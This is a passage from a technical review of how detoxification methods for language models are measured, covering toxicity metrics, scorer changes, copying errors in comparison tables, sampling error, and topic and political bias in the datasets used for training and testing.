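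The formula can also convert a toxicity probability into a rate per continuation. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, DExperts lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 52.0% to 12.8%. If all prompts had the same rate, this would correspond to a fall from 2.9% to 0.5% per continuation. This relative reduction is slightly larger than the reported one, but a person reading one continuation at a time would seldom notice it, because most continuations were harmless to begin with. When people compared single continuations from the two models, they picked DExperts as the less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than GPT-2.

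Real prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic text, and this changes the toxicity probability a great deal. Suppose the average rate is again 2%, but a tenth of the prompts have a rate of 20% and the rest never lead to toxic text. The toxicity probability is then about 10% instead of 40%. Halving the rate on the risky prompts lowers it only to 9.3%, whereas eliminating toxic text on half of those prompts lowers it to 5%, although both changes bring the average rate to 1%. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. If a treatment cut the average rate to 1% but spread the remaining toxic text evenly over all prompts, the toxicity probability would rise from 10% to 22%. Reporting the toxic fraction as well would reveal this.

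The number of draws matters for the same reason. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, without a prompt, reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Yet when they compared detoxification methods, they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM instead of 25. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2. It had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, 17%, followed by 23% for DAPT, which trains the model further on non-toxic documents. With 25 draws, PPLM's figure could have been as high as $1-0.83^{2.5}\approx 37\%$ if all prompts carried the same risk, and between 17% and 37% if they did not. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which of the two methods was better.

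### Absolute and relative reduction

If the untreated model scores $B$ and the treated model $T$, the absolute reduction is $B-T$ and the relative reduction is $(B-T)/B$. The absolute reduction depends heavily on how toxic the untreated model was on the chosen prompts. *DeStein* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 Large on a mixture of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts, and DExperts reduced its expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.270. *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) used 10,000 non-toxic prompts and found 0.39 before DExperts and 0.21 after. The absolute reductions are 0.29 and 0.18, but the relative reductions are fairly close, at 52% and 46%.

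A relative reduction can mislead when the starting rate is low. A fall from 0.4% to 0.1% is a 75% reduction, but it means that only three fewer prompts in a thousand lead to toxic output. Reporting $B$ and $T$ lets the reader calculate both the relative and the absolute reduction.

Both calculations assume that the same scorer produced $B$ and $T$. If a new version of the scorer lowers every score by a quarter, rescoring both models gives the same relative reduction. But if a researcher rescores only the untreated model and copies $T$ from an old paper, $B$ falls while $T$ stays the same, and the paper's method appears less effective than it was. Scoring both models' texts on the same day prevents this.

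### The GPT-2 Large comparison table

This error affects a table in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025), which presents a steering method called LTLA. At each step, a small statistical model estimates how likely the rest of the text is to stay non-toxic, and the program raises or lowers the probability of each possible next token accordingly. The table compares LTLA with ten other methods on GPT-2 Large. The untreated model has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385. PPLM, a method designed to reduce toxicity, appears to have raised it by 35%, to 0.520, and DAPT appears to have raised it to 0.428.

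Neither method did so in the original experiments. The two figures come from Liu and colleagues, who scored their texts in 2021, when the untreated model scored 0.527. The figures reached the new table through *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025), which lists the results it took from earlier papers: PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts from Liu and colleagues, and four others from two 2022 papers. Weng and colleagues measured the untreated model themselves, with a later version of Perspective that gave lower scores. In the table by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, every row except LTLA matches the 2025 table to the last digit on toxicity and perplexity. Both tables also contain the copying error described below.

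In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing texts from PPLM, DAPT and GeDi for the *Goodtriever* comparison and reran DExperts from scratch. The table below gives expected maximum toxicity and the change from the untreated model.

| Method | Scored in 2021 (untreated 0.527) | November 2025 table (untreated 0.385) | Scored in 2023 (untreated 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.520 (1% lower) | 0.520 (35% higher) | 0.38 (3% lower) |
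| DAPT | 0.428 (19% lower) | 0.428 (11% higher) | 0.27 (31% lower) |
| GeDi | 0.363 (31% lower) | 0.363 (6% lower) | 0.24 (38% lower) |
| DExperts | 0.314 (40% lower) | 0.314 (18% lower) | 0.21 (46% lower) |

With a consistent scorer, PPLM barely changes the toxicity of GPT-2 Large, and the other three methods reduce it substantially. The middle column understates the effect of all four. The comparison between DExperts and LTLA changes most. The mixed table gives toxicity probabilities of 12.8% for DExperts and 1.5% for LTLA, but in the 2023 run DExperts had 2%, at slightly lower perplexity than LTLA. The untreated model scored almost the same in 2023 as in the later measurement, so the scorer probably changed little in between, and most of LTLA's apparent lead over DExperts comes from the copied 12.8%.

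LTLA's reduction relative to the untreated model is more reliable, since the same research group measured both models. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.385 to 0.152 (60%), and toxicity probability fell from 25.4% to 1.5% (94%). The percentages differ partly because even a model that never writes abuse has a highest score for each prompt, which counts toward expected maximum toxicity but not toward toxicity probability. The 1.5% of prompts with a toxic continuation can contribute at most 0.015 to the average of 0.152, so at least nine-tenths of that average comes from prompts on which no continuation crossed the toxicity threshold.

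The table also misreports the result for FUDGE, which steers with a classifier trained on unfinished texts. It lists an expected maximum of 0.302, but the source of the row, *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022), gives 0.437 for FUDGE and 0.302 for DExperts, so somebody evidently copied from the wrong line. The labels are inconsistent too. Yidou-Weng and colleagues call the fall from 0.254 to 0.015 a reduction in "average toxicity" in their introduction and in "maximum toxicity" when they discuss the results, but the full table in their appendix lists both numbers as toxicity probabilities. In their results for Qwen2-VL, a model that captions images, the "average" (0.249) is higher than the "maximum" (0.087), which is impossible if the labels are right.

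### Perplexity and variety of the output

A model that outputs only full stops has no toxicity, so these tables also include checks on the quality of the text. For fluency, a larger model, usually GPT-2 XL, computes the perplexity of each continuation. For variety, researchers count distinct n-grams, meaning different sequences of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{dist-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-token sequences}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

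If each word is one token, "we love it we love it we love it" has nine tokens and three different pairs, so its dist-2 is 3/9, or 0.33. The count pools all 25 continuations of a prompt, and the scores are averages over prompts. A 20-token text contains 18 three-token sequences, so its dist-3 cannot exceed 0.90, and untreated GPT-2's 0.85 is close to that maximum.

Low perplexity can be a sign of repetition. FUDGE's outputs have a perplexity of 12.97, half that of the untreated model, but their diversity (dist-1) falls from 0.58 to 0.47. Kumar and colleagues therefore rank methods by how close their perplexity is to that of untreated text, in either direction. When Weng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large by preference optimisation, perplexity also improved, from 25.6 to 21.6, while dist-2 fell from 0.87 to 0.76. The entropy of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable they are, fell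 from 52 to 40, so the model became less toxic partly by writing less varied text.

A model's perplexity can be judged by its distance from the baseline only if both come from the same measurement. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tested *Quark*, a reinforcement learning method that uses Perspective as its reward, and reported that perplexity worsened slightly, from 11.31 for untreated GPT-2 to 12.47 after treatment. Liu and colleagues had measured 25.45 for the same untreated model, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The later tables list 12.47 beside an untreated figure of 25.57, and Weng and colleagues struck the 12.47 through as a sign of unnatural repetition. Quark did lose some variety (dist-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.80), but the large apparent fall in perplexity is another result of mixing sources.

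Bad text can also be varied, and random words would score close to the maximum for distinct n-grams. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to make text more positive, perplexity rose from 29 to 142, which suggests badly damaged prose, but dist-2 was slightly higher than for the untreated model. A few terrible texts can dominate average perplexity. In a test by Yidou-Weng and colleagues in which a model had to include given keywords, the average was 39.6 and the worst text had 1,569.5. One such text among a hundred ordinary ones adds about 15 points to the mean.

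Checking both measures together catches repetition and gibberish, but not fluent text that ignores the prompt. A model would pass if it continued a prompt about a strike with 25 different, well-formed sentences about gardening. It would also pass if it wrote the same 25 sentences for every prompt, because distinct n-grams are counted separately for each prompt. Liu and colleagues asked human raters whether continuations followed naturally from the prompt, as did Lu and colleagues in the *Quark* paper. Such ratings would reveal that the gardening sentences were off topic, but detecting that a model writes about fewer subjects overall requires measures of content coverage.

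### What the 20-token cut does

Twenty tokens is about one sentence. The limit cuts some words in half and can end a text before any abuse appears. For example, "The mayor has held this office for twelve years, and in all that time she has been nothing but" is harmless, but the next word could be an insult. A method that only delayed insults past the limit would therefore appear to reduce toxicity. The limit also hides other damage. Kumar and colleagues found that many of their method's 50-token outputs ended in repetition, a problem they did not report at 20 tokens.

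A longer answer is more likely to contain abuse. If each 20-token stretch independently has a 2% chance of being toxic, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one toxic stretch. But a scorer that reads the whole answer at once may miss it, because one insult in a page of harmless prose can have little effect on the overall score. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested continuations of 1,000 tokens. The untreated model's expected maximum toxicity was 0.369, slightly lower than the 0.385 for short texts, and LTLA's was 0.156. This is some evidence that LTLA's effect lasts beyond the first sentence. But they do not state how many prompts or continuations they used, and fewer continuations would also lower the expected maximum. Scoring long texts sentence by sentence would distinguish texts without abuse from those where harmless prose hides it in the overall score.

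Length also affects the quality checks. In the same experiment, the untreated model's perplexity was 13.7 instead of 25.6, and its dist-3 was 0.95 instead of 0.86. Perplexity and dist-3 are therefore comparable only between texts of the same length.

### Sampling error and what to report

Few of these papers give confidence intervals. Gehman and colleagues print a standard deviation beside each expected maximum, such as 0.22 for GPT-2's 0.51 on non-toxic prompts, but this describes how much prompts differ, not how uncertain the average is. The 95% interval for the average is roughly

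$$\pm\,1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across prompts. With $\sigma=0.22$ this is ±0.004 for 10,000 prompts and ±0.014 for 1,000. Liu and colleagues tested PPLM on only 1,000 prompts to save computing time, so its 0.520 against the untreated model's 0.527 is compatible with no effect at all. The same goes for small differences between the best methods. LTLA's toxicity probability of 1.5% and the 1.6% of its predecessor TRACE differ by about ten prompts if both tests used the customary 10,000, and chance alone could easily produce that.

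The sample size in the formula is the number of prompts. The 25 continuations of one prompt resemble each other, so treating 250,000 texts as independent would make the interval far too narrow. A simple way to get an interval for the reduction itself is to draw prompts at random from the test set with replacement, keeping all their continuations from both models, recompute the reduction, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. It accounts for sampling variation but not for the scorer's mistakes, which more prompts will not remove.

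An adequate report gives this interval together with the scores of both models, the number and source of the prompts, the number and length of the continuations, the sampling settings and the threshold. It includes the toxic fraction, so that readers can distinguish a lower rate of toxic continuations from a change in the spread of scores. It names the scorer and gives its exact version, or the dates of scoring if the scorer is an online service without versions. Lu and colleagues, for example, state in the *Quark* paper that they queried Perspective between January and May 2022. The report also marks any row copied from another paper. Publishing the continuations matters most, because without them nobody could have shown that PPLM had not made GPT-2 more toxic.

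## Choosing the toxic text and the prompts

A detoxification experiment needs one collection of toxic text to teach the method what to avoid and another to supply prompts for testing the result. If the first collection covers few topics, the method may learn to avoid those topics instead of toxic language. Prompts that cover few topics can hide this mistake, because the model never has to write about the topics it avoids.

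Researchers pair training text with test prompts in different ways. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on documents from a web collection and tested it on prompts from other documents in the same collection. In *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a small helper model on WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 examples meant to teach chat models safe behaviour, and tested it on half-finished web sentences. Toxicity fell by less than 0.6 percentage points in three of their four models and by 3.3 points in the other. One possible reason is that the WildJailbreak examples and the web sentences have little in common, but they did not test this.

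### How researchers built the main sets

Gehman and colleagues built **RealToxicityPrompts** from OpenWebText, 38 gigabytes of English pages that Reddit users had linked to. The topics therefore depend on what those users linked to. They scored sentences for toxicity with Perspective API, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt. The labels are Perspective's scores for each half. The set is far more toxic than its source, since half its sentences score 0.5 or more, compared with about 2% of OpenWebText documents. But the toxicity usually falls in only one half of a sentence, and just 22% of the prompts count as toxic. The set was still the usual choice for testing base models in 2026.

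**ToxiGen.** Collections of online abuse contain few harmless sentences about minorities and little abuse without swear words. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* to fill both gaps. They gathered harmless sentences about 13 groups from blogs and news articles, and hostile ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed these examples to GPT-3, which wrote similar sentences. The dataset contains 274,186 statements, roughly 10,000 hostile and 10,000 harmless for each group. The groups include Black, Jewish, Muslim and Mexican people, women, LGBTQ+ people and people with disabilities. The researchers deliberately left out white and heterosexual people.

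ToxiGen labels a statement toxic if the examples shown to GPT-3 were toxic, whether or not GPT-3 followed them. In a check of statements from 62 toxic prompts, human raters agreed with the toxic label 68% of the time, with a margin of error of about 12 points. They agreed 40% of the time for a smaller part of the set, in which a search procedure steered GPT-3 towards sentences that would fool a classifier. The "harmless" labels were right more than 90% of the time in both parts. The figure in the paper's abstract, that 94.5% of toxic examples are hate speech, appears to be a share of the statements that raters had already judged toxic.

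Researchers in 2025 and 2026 used ToxiGen to test both detoxified models and classifiers. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) used 1,200 of its statements, about six groups, to test how well language models given personas detect hate speech. Each ToxiGen record contains both the examples shown to GPT-3 and the statement GPT-3 wrote, so "tested on ToxiGen" can refer to either. Surana and colleagues used the examples as prompts, while *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, used the statements GPT-3 wrote.

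**Dynamically Generated Hate Speech.** Shao and colleagues used this set to build their method in 2026. It comes from *Learning from the Worst*, for which Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked 20 trained annotators to write text that a classifier would misjudge. They retrained the classifier on the results and repeated the exercise, for four rounds in all. Of the set's 41,255 entries, 54% are hateful. Annotators labelled the kind of hate and its target from the second round on. The most frequent targets are Black people (2,278 entries), women (2,192), Jewish people (1,293) and Muslims (1,144). The set also has 823 entries against immigrants and 533 against refugees.

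After the first round, half of the entries are slightly edited versions of other entries, with the opposite label. One way to turn hate into "not hate" was to replace "black people" with "the local council". An insult to a council is not hate speech, but it is toxic by the definition that most detoxification tests use. A researcher who treated all the "not hate" entries as civil text would therefore train a method on some insults labelled as acceptable.

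Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) made the prompts in *BOLD* from Wikipedia sentences that mention a person, profession, religion or ideology near the beginning, cutting each sentence off after six to nine words. Of the 23,679 prompts, 10,195 concern professions, 7,657 race, 3,204 gender, 1,984 political ideology and 639 religion. One political prompt reads "Fascism accepts forms of modernism that". Such prompts introduce a doctrine in the tone of an encyclopedia and are very different from an argument about an election.

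The models seldom wrote toxic text. Across five model versions, Dhamala and colleagues found four toxic texts in the political domain, or about one in 2,500 if each version wrote one text per prompt. That is too few to show convincingly that a detoxification method reduces toxicity. The set is more useful for comparing how favourably models write about different groups. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists it as a benchmark for social bias and warns that it inherits Wikipedia's biases. Before scoring, Dhamala and colleagues replaced the names of ideologies and religions with "XYZ" so that the names themselves could not affect the score, a precaution that other tests could copy.

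*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the design of RealToxicityPrompts to 17 languages, with 25,000 prompts in each and 425,000 in total. It also draws equally from four bands of Perspective scores, but it halves whole documents instead of sentences, so its prompts average about 400 tokens instead of 12. A filter had already removed pages containing bad words from one of its main sources, and in nine languages fewer than one in 10,000 documents was toxic. The team made up the shortfall by machine-translating about 70,000 toxic documents into those languages. These translations account for nearly a third of the prompts in each of the nine languages, and probably most of the toxic ones. A highly toxic Korean prompt may therefore reflect a dispute in another country.

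### Selection by score

Scoring sentences for toxicity is a quick way to find toxic text, but the scorer's mistakes affect what gets selected. Suppose 200 of 10,000 web sentences are toxic, and the scorer puts 160 of them above the threshold, along with 100 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Of the 260 selected sentences, 38% are harmless. Suppose also that the scorer flags harmless sentences about gay people too often, so that 30 of the 100 false alarms come from the 300 such sentences on the web list. Those sentences then make up 30% of the false alarms but only 3% of the harmless text. The 40 toxic sentences the scorer missed will mostly express contempt in polite words. A method trained on this selection will learn to treat mentions of gay people as slightly toxic and will get few examples of polite contempt.

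The Twitch audit shows that selection by score has benefits too. Its hateful sample consists of 20,000 ToxiGen statements that came from toxic prompts and scored between 0.8 and 1.0 on a classifier. Since many of ToxiGen's toxic labels are wrong, the score requirement removes a lot of harmless text. But it also removes hateful statements that the classifier missed, and Twitch's filters may miss the same ones. The audit may therefore make the filters look better than they are.

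Selection by score also becomes outdated when the scorer changes. Many studies report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, usually dividing them by the scores published in 2020. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of five models, first with the prompts grouped by the old scores and then with the prompts regrouped by new ones. Measured toxicity was higher with the new grouping, especially for toxic prompts, presumably because the milder prompts had moved to the non-toxic group.

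For the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues chose prompts that had led every one of their untreated models (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of a model called CTRL) to write at least one text scoring 0.9 or more. They report 1,225 such prompts, while Tian and colleagues count 1,199 in the subset they downloaded. Many of the prompts are themselves abusive, while others are inoffensive but open a quotation or end with a phrase like "full of".

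Because the prompts were selected using the models' output, some are on the list partly by luck. If GPT-2 produces extreme abuse in 2% of its continuations of a prompt, that prompt has a 40% chance of meeting the criterion for GPT-2 in 25 continuations. New continuations of the same prompt will usually be milder, even without detoxification. Requiring extreme abuse from all five models reduces this effect but does not remove it, so researchers need fresh continuations from the untreated model as well as the treated one. The subset also omits prompts that elicit such text only from newer models.

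A low toxicity score is easy to misread when the prompts are this abusive. Tian and colleagues print two examples of their method's output, and both have the same detoxified continuation, "up the upcoming re-election", although one prompt complains about "liberal nutjob Hollywood celebrities" and the other is a string of insults. This may be a copying error. If it is not, the second continuation is non-toxic only because it is unrelated to its prompt.

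### Topic bias in collections of abuse

Abuse is rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Researchers who need thousands of examples must therefore search for them. Some start from a random sample and add likely cases, such as comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Others search for words or pages that attract abuse, and their choice of words or pages determines which topics the collection covers.

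Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on each of six datasets, then tested it on held-out posts from that dataset and on the other five datasets. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are abusive with the share of abusive texts that are flagged, and averaged the score over the abusive and non-abusive classes. "Explicit" is the share of abusive posts that contain a word from a list of abusive terms.

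| Dataset | Sampling | Explicit | F1 on own dataset | Average F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Random, boosted | 77% | 88 | 70 |
| Tweets (Founta) | Random, boosted | 76% | 87 | 69 |
| Mixed sources (Razavi) | Random, boosted | 65% | 83 | 66 |
| Mixed sources (Warner) | By topic | 51% | 72 | 55 |
| Tweets (Waseem and Hovy) | By topic | 44% | 81 | 58 |
| Facebook posts | By topic | 33% | 70 | 63 |

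Abuse without abusive words should be harder to detect, and the scores in the fourth column mostly fall as the share of explicit abuse falls. The exception is Waseem and Hovy's set of 16,165 tweets, on which the classifier does surprisingly well. Its score drops by 22 points when it is tested on other datasets, the largest drop in the table.

The subjects of the tweets explain this. Many of the abusive tweets are about whether women should commentate on football, and the words most closely tied to abuse include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In the Founta tweets, the corresponding words are nearly all profanities. When Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport", it flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) instead describes the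 sexist tweets as mostly about an Australian television show, which is also a narrow subject.

The tweets also have few authors. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A method that learned from these tweets could easily pick up one person's habits.

Searching by keyword can also bring in text that is offensive but not abusive. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), it increases the number of offensive posts in a dataset but lowers the proportion of them that are abusive, because people also swear without attacking anyone.

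The six datasets differ in source as well as sampling. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) compares both sampling strategies within each of two sources. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class alone was 66 with random sampling and 52 when comments were selected by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". On comments from the Civil Comments platform, the scores were 34 and 29, respectively. F1 differed more between the sources than between the strategies, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more. The Facebook row of the table also shows only a small drop on other datasets despite topic sampling. But Razo and Kübler did not test whether their topic samples cause false alarms on harmless text about the same topics, so their results do not contradict the football experiment.

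Civil text can be just as skewed toward certain topics. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, sorted 160,000 Wikipedia comments into 20 topics and found that 54% of the comments were about Wikipedia itself, such as page edits, sources and deleted images. These topics accounted for 58% of the normal comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier can therefore learn to treat talk about editing articles as a sign of civility, which doesn't help it on Twitter. Removing all of these comments did not hurt the classifier's performance on Wikipedia, and it improved detection of both abusive and harmless tweets.

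Larger models still have this problem. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested classifiers built on large language models and found that they tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hate, and hateful tweets discussing the American far right as harmless. One classifier gave "The state should refuse entry to Jews" a 0.70 probability of being hate, and gave the same sentence about white people 0.61.

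Datasets differ partly because they define hate differently, and better sampling will not fix that. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) adapts a classifier to a new dataset by having a language model label some of that dataset's texts. This substantially improved performance without any human labels from the new dataset, but the classifier learns the definition of hate reflected in the language model's labels.

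### What a method learns about one word

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 toxic and 1,000 civil texts, and the word "immigrants" appears in 30% of the toxic ones and 3% of the civil ones.

| | Toxic | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "immigrants" | 300 | 30 |
| Does not contain it | 700 | 970 |

Of the 330 texts with the word, 91% are toxic. A classifier that knew only this would give "The library offers evening classes for immigrants" a toxicity score of 0.91. If 2% of ordinary web text is toxic and the word is ten times as common in toxic text there too, the true figure is

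$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{0.30}{0.03}\approx 0.20,\qquad p\approx 17\%$$

so a filter that removed every text with the word would be wrong five times out of six.

Steering has a similar effect on the model's output. In DExperts, the helper model trained on toxic text would assign the word "immigrants" about ten times the probability that the helper trained on civil text would. With the strength setting of 1.5 that Surana and colleagues used, steering divides the word's weight by $10^{1.5}$, or about 32. If the untreated model had a 3% chance of writing "immigrants" next, the steered model would have a chance of about 0.1%. Toxicity scores would fall, partly because the model had almost stopped mentioning immigrants.

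Real classifiers and helper models use the whole sentence, so the effect is weaker when other words make the tone clear and should be strongest in short, plain sentences.

Even if the word really is more common in abuse, an association between the subject and toxicity is harmful in detoxification, which is meant to let the model write about immigrants without abusing them. The same association would be useful to a moderator deciding which comments to read first. The researcher can remove the association by replacing 270 of the civil texts that lack the word with 270 civil texts that contain it. The word then appears in 300 texts of each kind and can't distinguish them by itself, so the method has to rely on other differences, such as the insults.

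### Auditing the topics before use

The quickest check is to list the words most closely tied to the toxic label. Wiegand and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w,\text{toxic})=\log_2\frac{p(w,\text{toxic})}{p(w)\,p(\text{toxic})}$$

For "immigrants" in the example this is $\log_2\frac{0.15}{0.165\times 0.5}\approx 0.86$, close to the maximum of 1 when half of the texts are toxic. A word that occurs only once, in a toxic text, reaches the maximum by chance, so it makes sense to ignore rare words. If the top of the list consists of insults, there is little to worry about. If it contains words like "football", the researcher should look for civil texts about football. The same list for the civil label would reveal a problem like Wikipedia's editing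 talk.

Looking at single words can miss a subject that people discuss in many terms. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used a topic model, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur in the same texts. They tried between 10 and 30 topics, chose 20 because that number gave the most coherent groups, and read the top ten words of each topic. The next step is to calculate the toxic share of each topic. In their data it was 97% for a topic made up of profanities, as expected, and 0.4% for one about editing pages. It averaged 16% in six topics that mostly concerned nationality, religion, gender or sexuality, compared with about 10% for the whole dataset. Ordinary topics with an unusually high or low share are worth checking.

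The same topic model can then sort the test prompts, to show which subjects appear in only one of the two collections. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are about 12 tokens each, which is too short to sort reliably, but the dataset also includes the second half of every sentence, so a researcher can sort the whole sentences instead.

Some biases involve the writer as well as the subject. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, used a topic model that included each tweet's label and the probability that its author was writing in African-American English. Most topics had no connection with the dialect, but a few were both more common in it and more often labelled abusive. Where author names are available, counting and limiting the number of texts per author is also worthwhile.

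These checks find suspicious topics but do not show whether a method has learned to treat the topics themselves as toxic. To test that, the researcher can repeat the football experiment with a few hundred harmless texts on the suspicious topic and count how many the trained classifier flags. Swapping group names in an otherwise identical sentence is a similar test that takes less work. If false alarms are frequent, the usual remedy is to add civil texts on that topic. This is easiest early on, and because a topic model needs no toxicity labels, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko recommend running one before paying annotators.

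## Politically contentious text

A political text has a topic (such as immigration), a stance (such as for or against admitting more immigrants) and a tone (civil or abusive). Detoxification should change only the tone. But a model's toxicity score can fall just as far if it stops writing about immigration, or argues only one side, as it would if it stopped insulting people.

### Changing one thing at a time

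Each sentence in this table differs from the first in one respect.

| What changes | Sentence |
|---|---|
| (Starting point) | The country should admit fewer immigrants, because it is short of homes. |
| Stance | The country should admit more immigrants, because it is short of nurses. |
| Tone | The country should admit fewer immigrants, and only a moron can't see that it is short of homes. |
| Topic | The country should build fewer airports, because it is short of passengers. |

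A good method would make the abusive sentence much less probable and leave the other three about as probable as before. It would also treat both sides alike, so a sentence calling people morons for wanting fewer nurses should become just as improbable.

Tone and stance are sometimes hard to separate. In *Detecting Multidimensional Political Incivility on Social Media*, Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues (2023) labelled 13,000 political tweets to distinguish impoliteness from political intolerance. "This damn housing policy is a disgrace" is impolite but threatens nobody's rights, whereas "Naturalised citizens should not have the vote" would shut a group out of politics, despite its polite wording. Many readers would find the second sentence more offensive, and making it politer wouldn't help, because they object to the stance itself. A researcher therefore has to decide before the test whether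 polite intolerance counts as toxic. If it does, a successful method will make the model express some political positions less often, and the researcher should say which ones.

### How often politics and abuse occur together

Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *The Constant in HATE*, collected 1.5 million Reddit comments in six languages and found the highest toxicity in communities about politics and world news. In English, the five most toxic topics were politics, news, activism, travel and sports.

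This ranking depends heavily on how Tufa and colleagues counted toxic comments. They labelled a comment toxic if it contained any word from a merged list, which included words that merely express negative sentiment. It is hard to discuss a war or a crime without such words. When native speakers checked about 1,500 comments in five of the languages, only 17% of the flagged comments were toxic. Tufa and colleagues chose the list anyway because it found 53% of the toxic comments, while Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.75, found 8%. Their definition of toxicity was broader than Perspective's and included propaganda, which probably explains part of the difference. The ranking is better evidence that political talk uses harsh vocabulary than that it is unusually abusive.

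Toxicity depends on where people talk as well as on the topic. In *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021) analyzed 2.8 billion Reddit comments and estimated that about 49% of the political ones came from communities where less than a quarter of comments were political, such as hobby forums. They used Perspective to score replies between left-leaning and right-leaning users. Political replies to the other side averaged 24.4% in these communities and 29.8% in political ones. Political replies between opponents in the non-political communities were even less toxic than those between allies in the political ones. Within the same kind of community, political replies were still more toxic than other replies.

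A researcher who collects political text only from political forums will get an unusually hostile sample. Civil political text is plentiful elsewhere, but it is scattered over thousands of small communities and harder to find.

Stance is also associated with toxicity. In *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026), 18.9% of left-leaning posts and 21.4% of right-leaning posts were toxic, compared with 4.0% of neutral ones. A method trained on such posts could learn to treat any political opinion as a sign of toxicity. Right-leaning posts had higher toxicity scores on foreign policy, while left-leaning posts had higher scores on the economy, healthcare and gun policy. Training on only one of these issues could therefore lead a method to associate one side's arguments with abuse.

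### Toxicity scorers on political text

Gervais, Dye and Chin tested Perspective on congressional tweets in *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025). Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human coding of political incivility, at any threshold. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that two out of three flagged tweets were civil and that Perspective missed two out of three uncivil ones.

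By contrast, Perspective ranked tweets sent to British election candidates well in the study by Vidgen, Staton and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, because F1 also depends on how rare incivility is, but the kind of text probably matters too. Members of the public swear at candidates, whereas politicians can attack each other without a rude word, as in "My opponent has sold this state to the highest bidder". Part of the low F1 also comes from using Perspective to measure political incivility when it was built to measure toxicity, which is a different concept. A detoxified model that wrote like a hostile politician could still get an excellent toxicity score.

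Averages over many texts may be more reliable than scores for single tweets. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) measured politicians' incivility with GPT-4.1 and repeated the analysis with Perspective. The two tools agreed on the patterns across parties but not on the trend over time or the differences between countries. The study attributes both disagreements to known weaknesses of Perspective, including its tendency to give low scores to text in less widely used languages.

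The scorer may also have a political leaning. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave language models left-wing or right-wing personas and asked them to detect hate speech against political groups. The small model Llama 3.1 8B flagged more text with a left-wing persona than with a right-wing one, no matter which group the text attacked. Larger models were instead more sensitive to attacks on their own persona's side. A few words in the instructions to a language model that judges toxicity can therefore change which attacks it flags. A judge that isn't told to take a side may behave differently.

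The election posts can't show whether scorers are politically biased. If right-leaning posts are scored as toxic slightly more often, the posts may be more abusive, or the scorer may be reacting to their vocabulary. A more direct test is to swap "Democrats" and "Republicans" in a few hundred sentences and compare the scores.

### An experiment with posts from 4chan

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) used political text to detoxify GPT-2 Small. Their toxic examples were excerpts from posts on the anonymous forum 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that Perspective had scored above 0.9. Their ordinary text was 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that also supplied RealToxicityPrompts.

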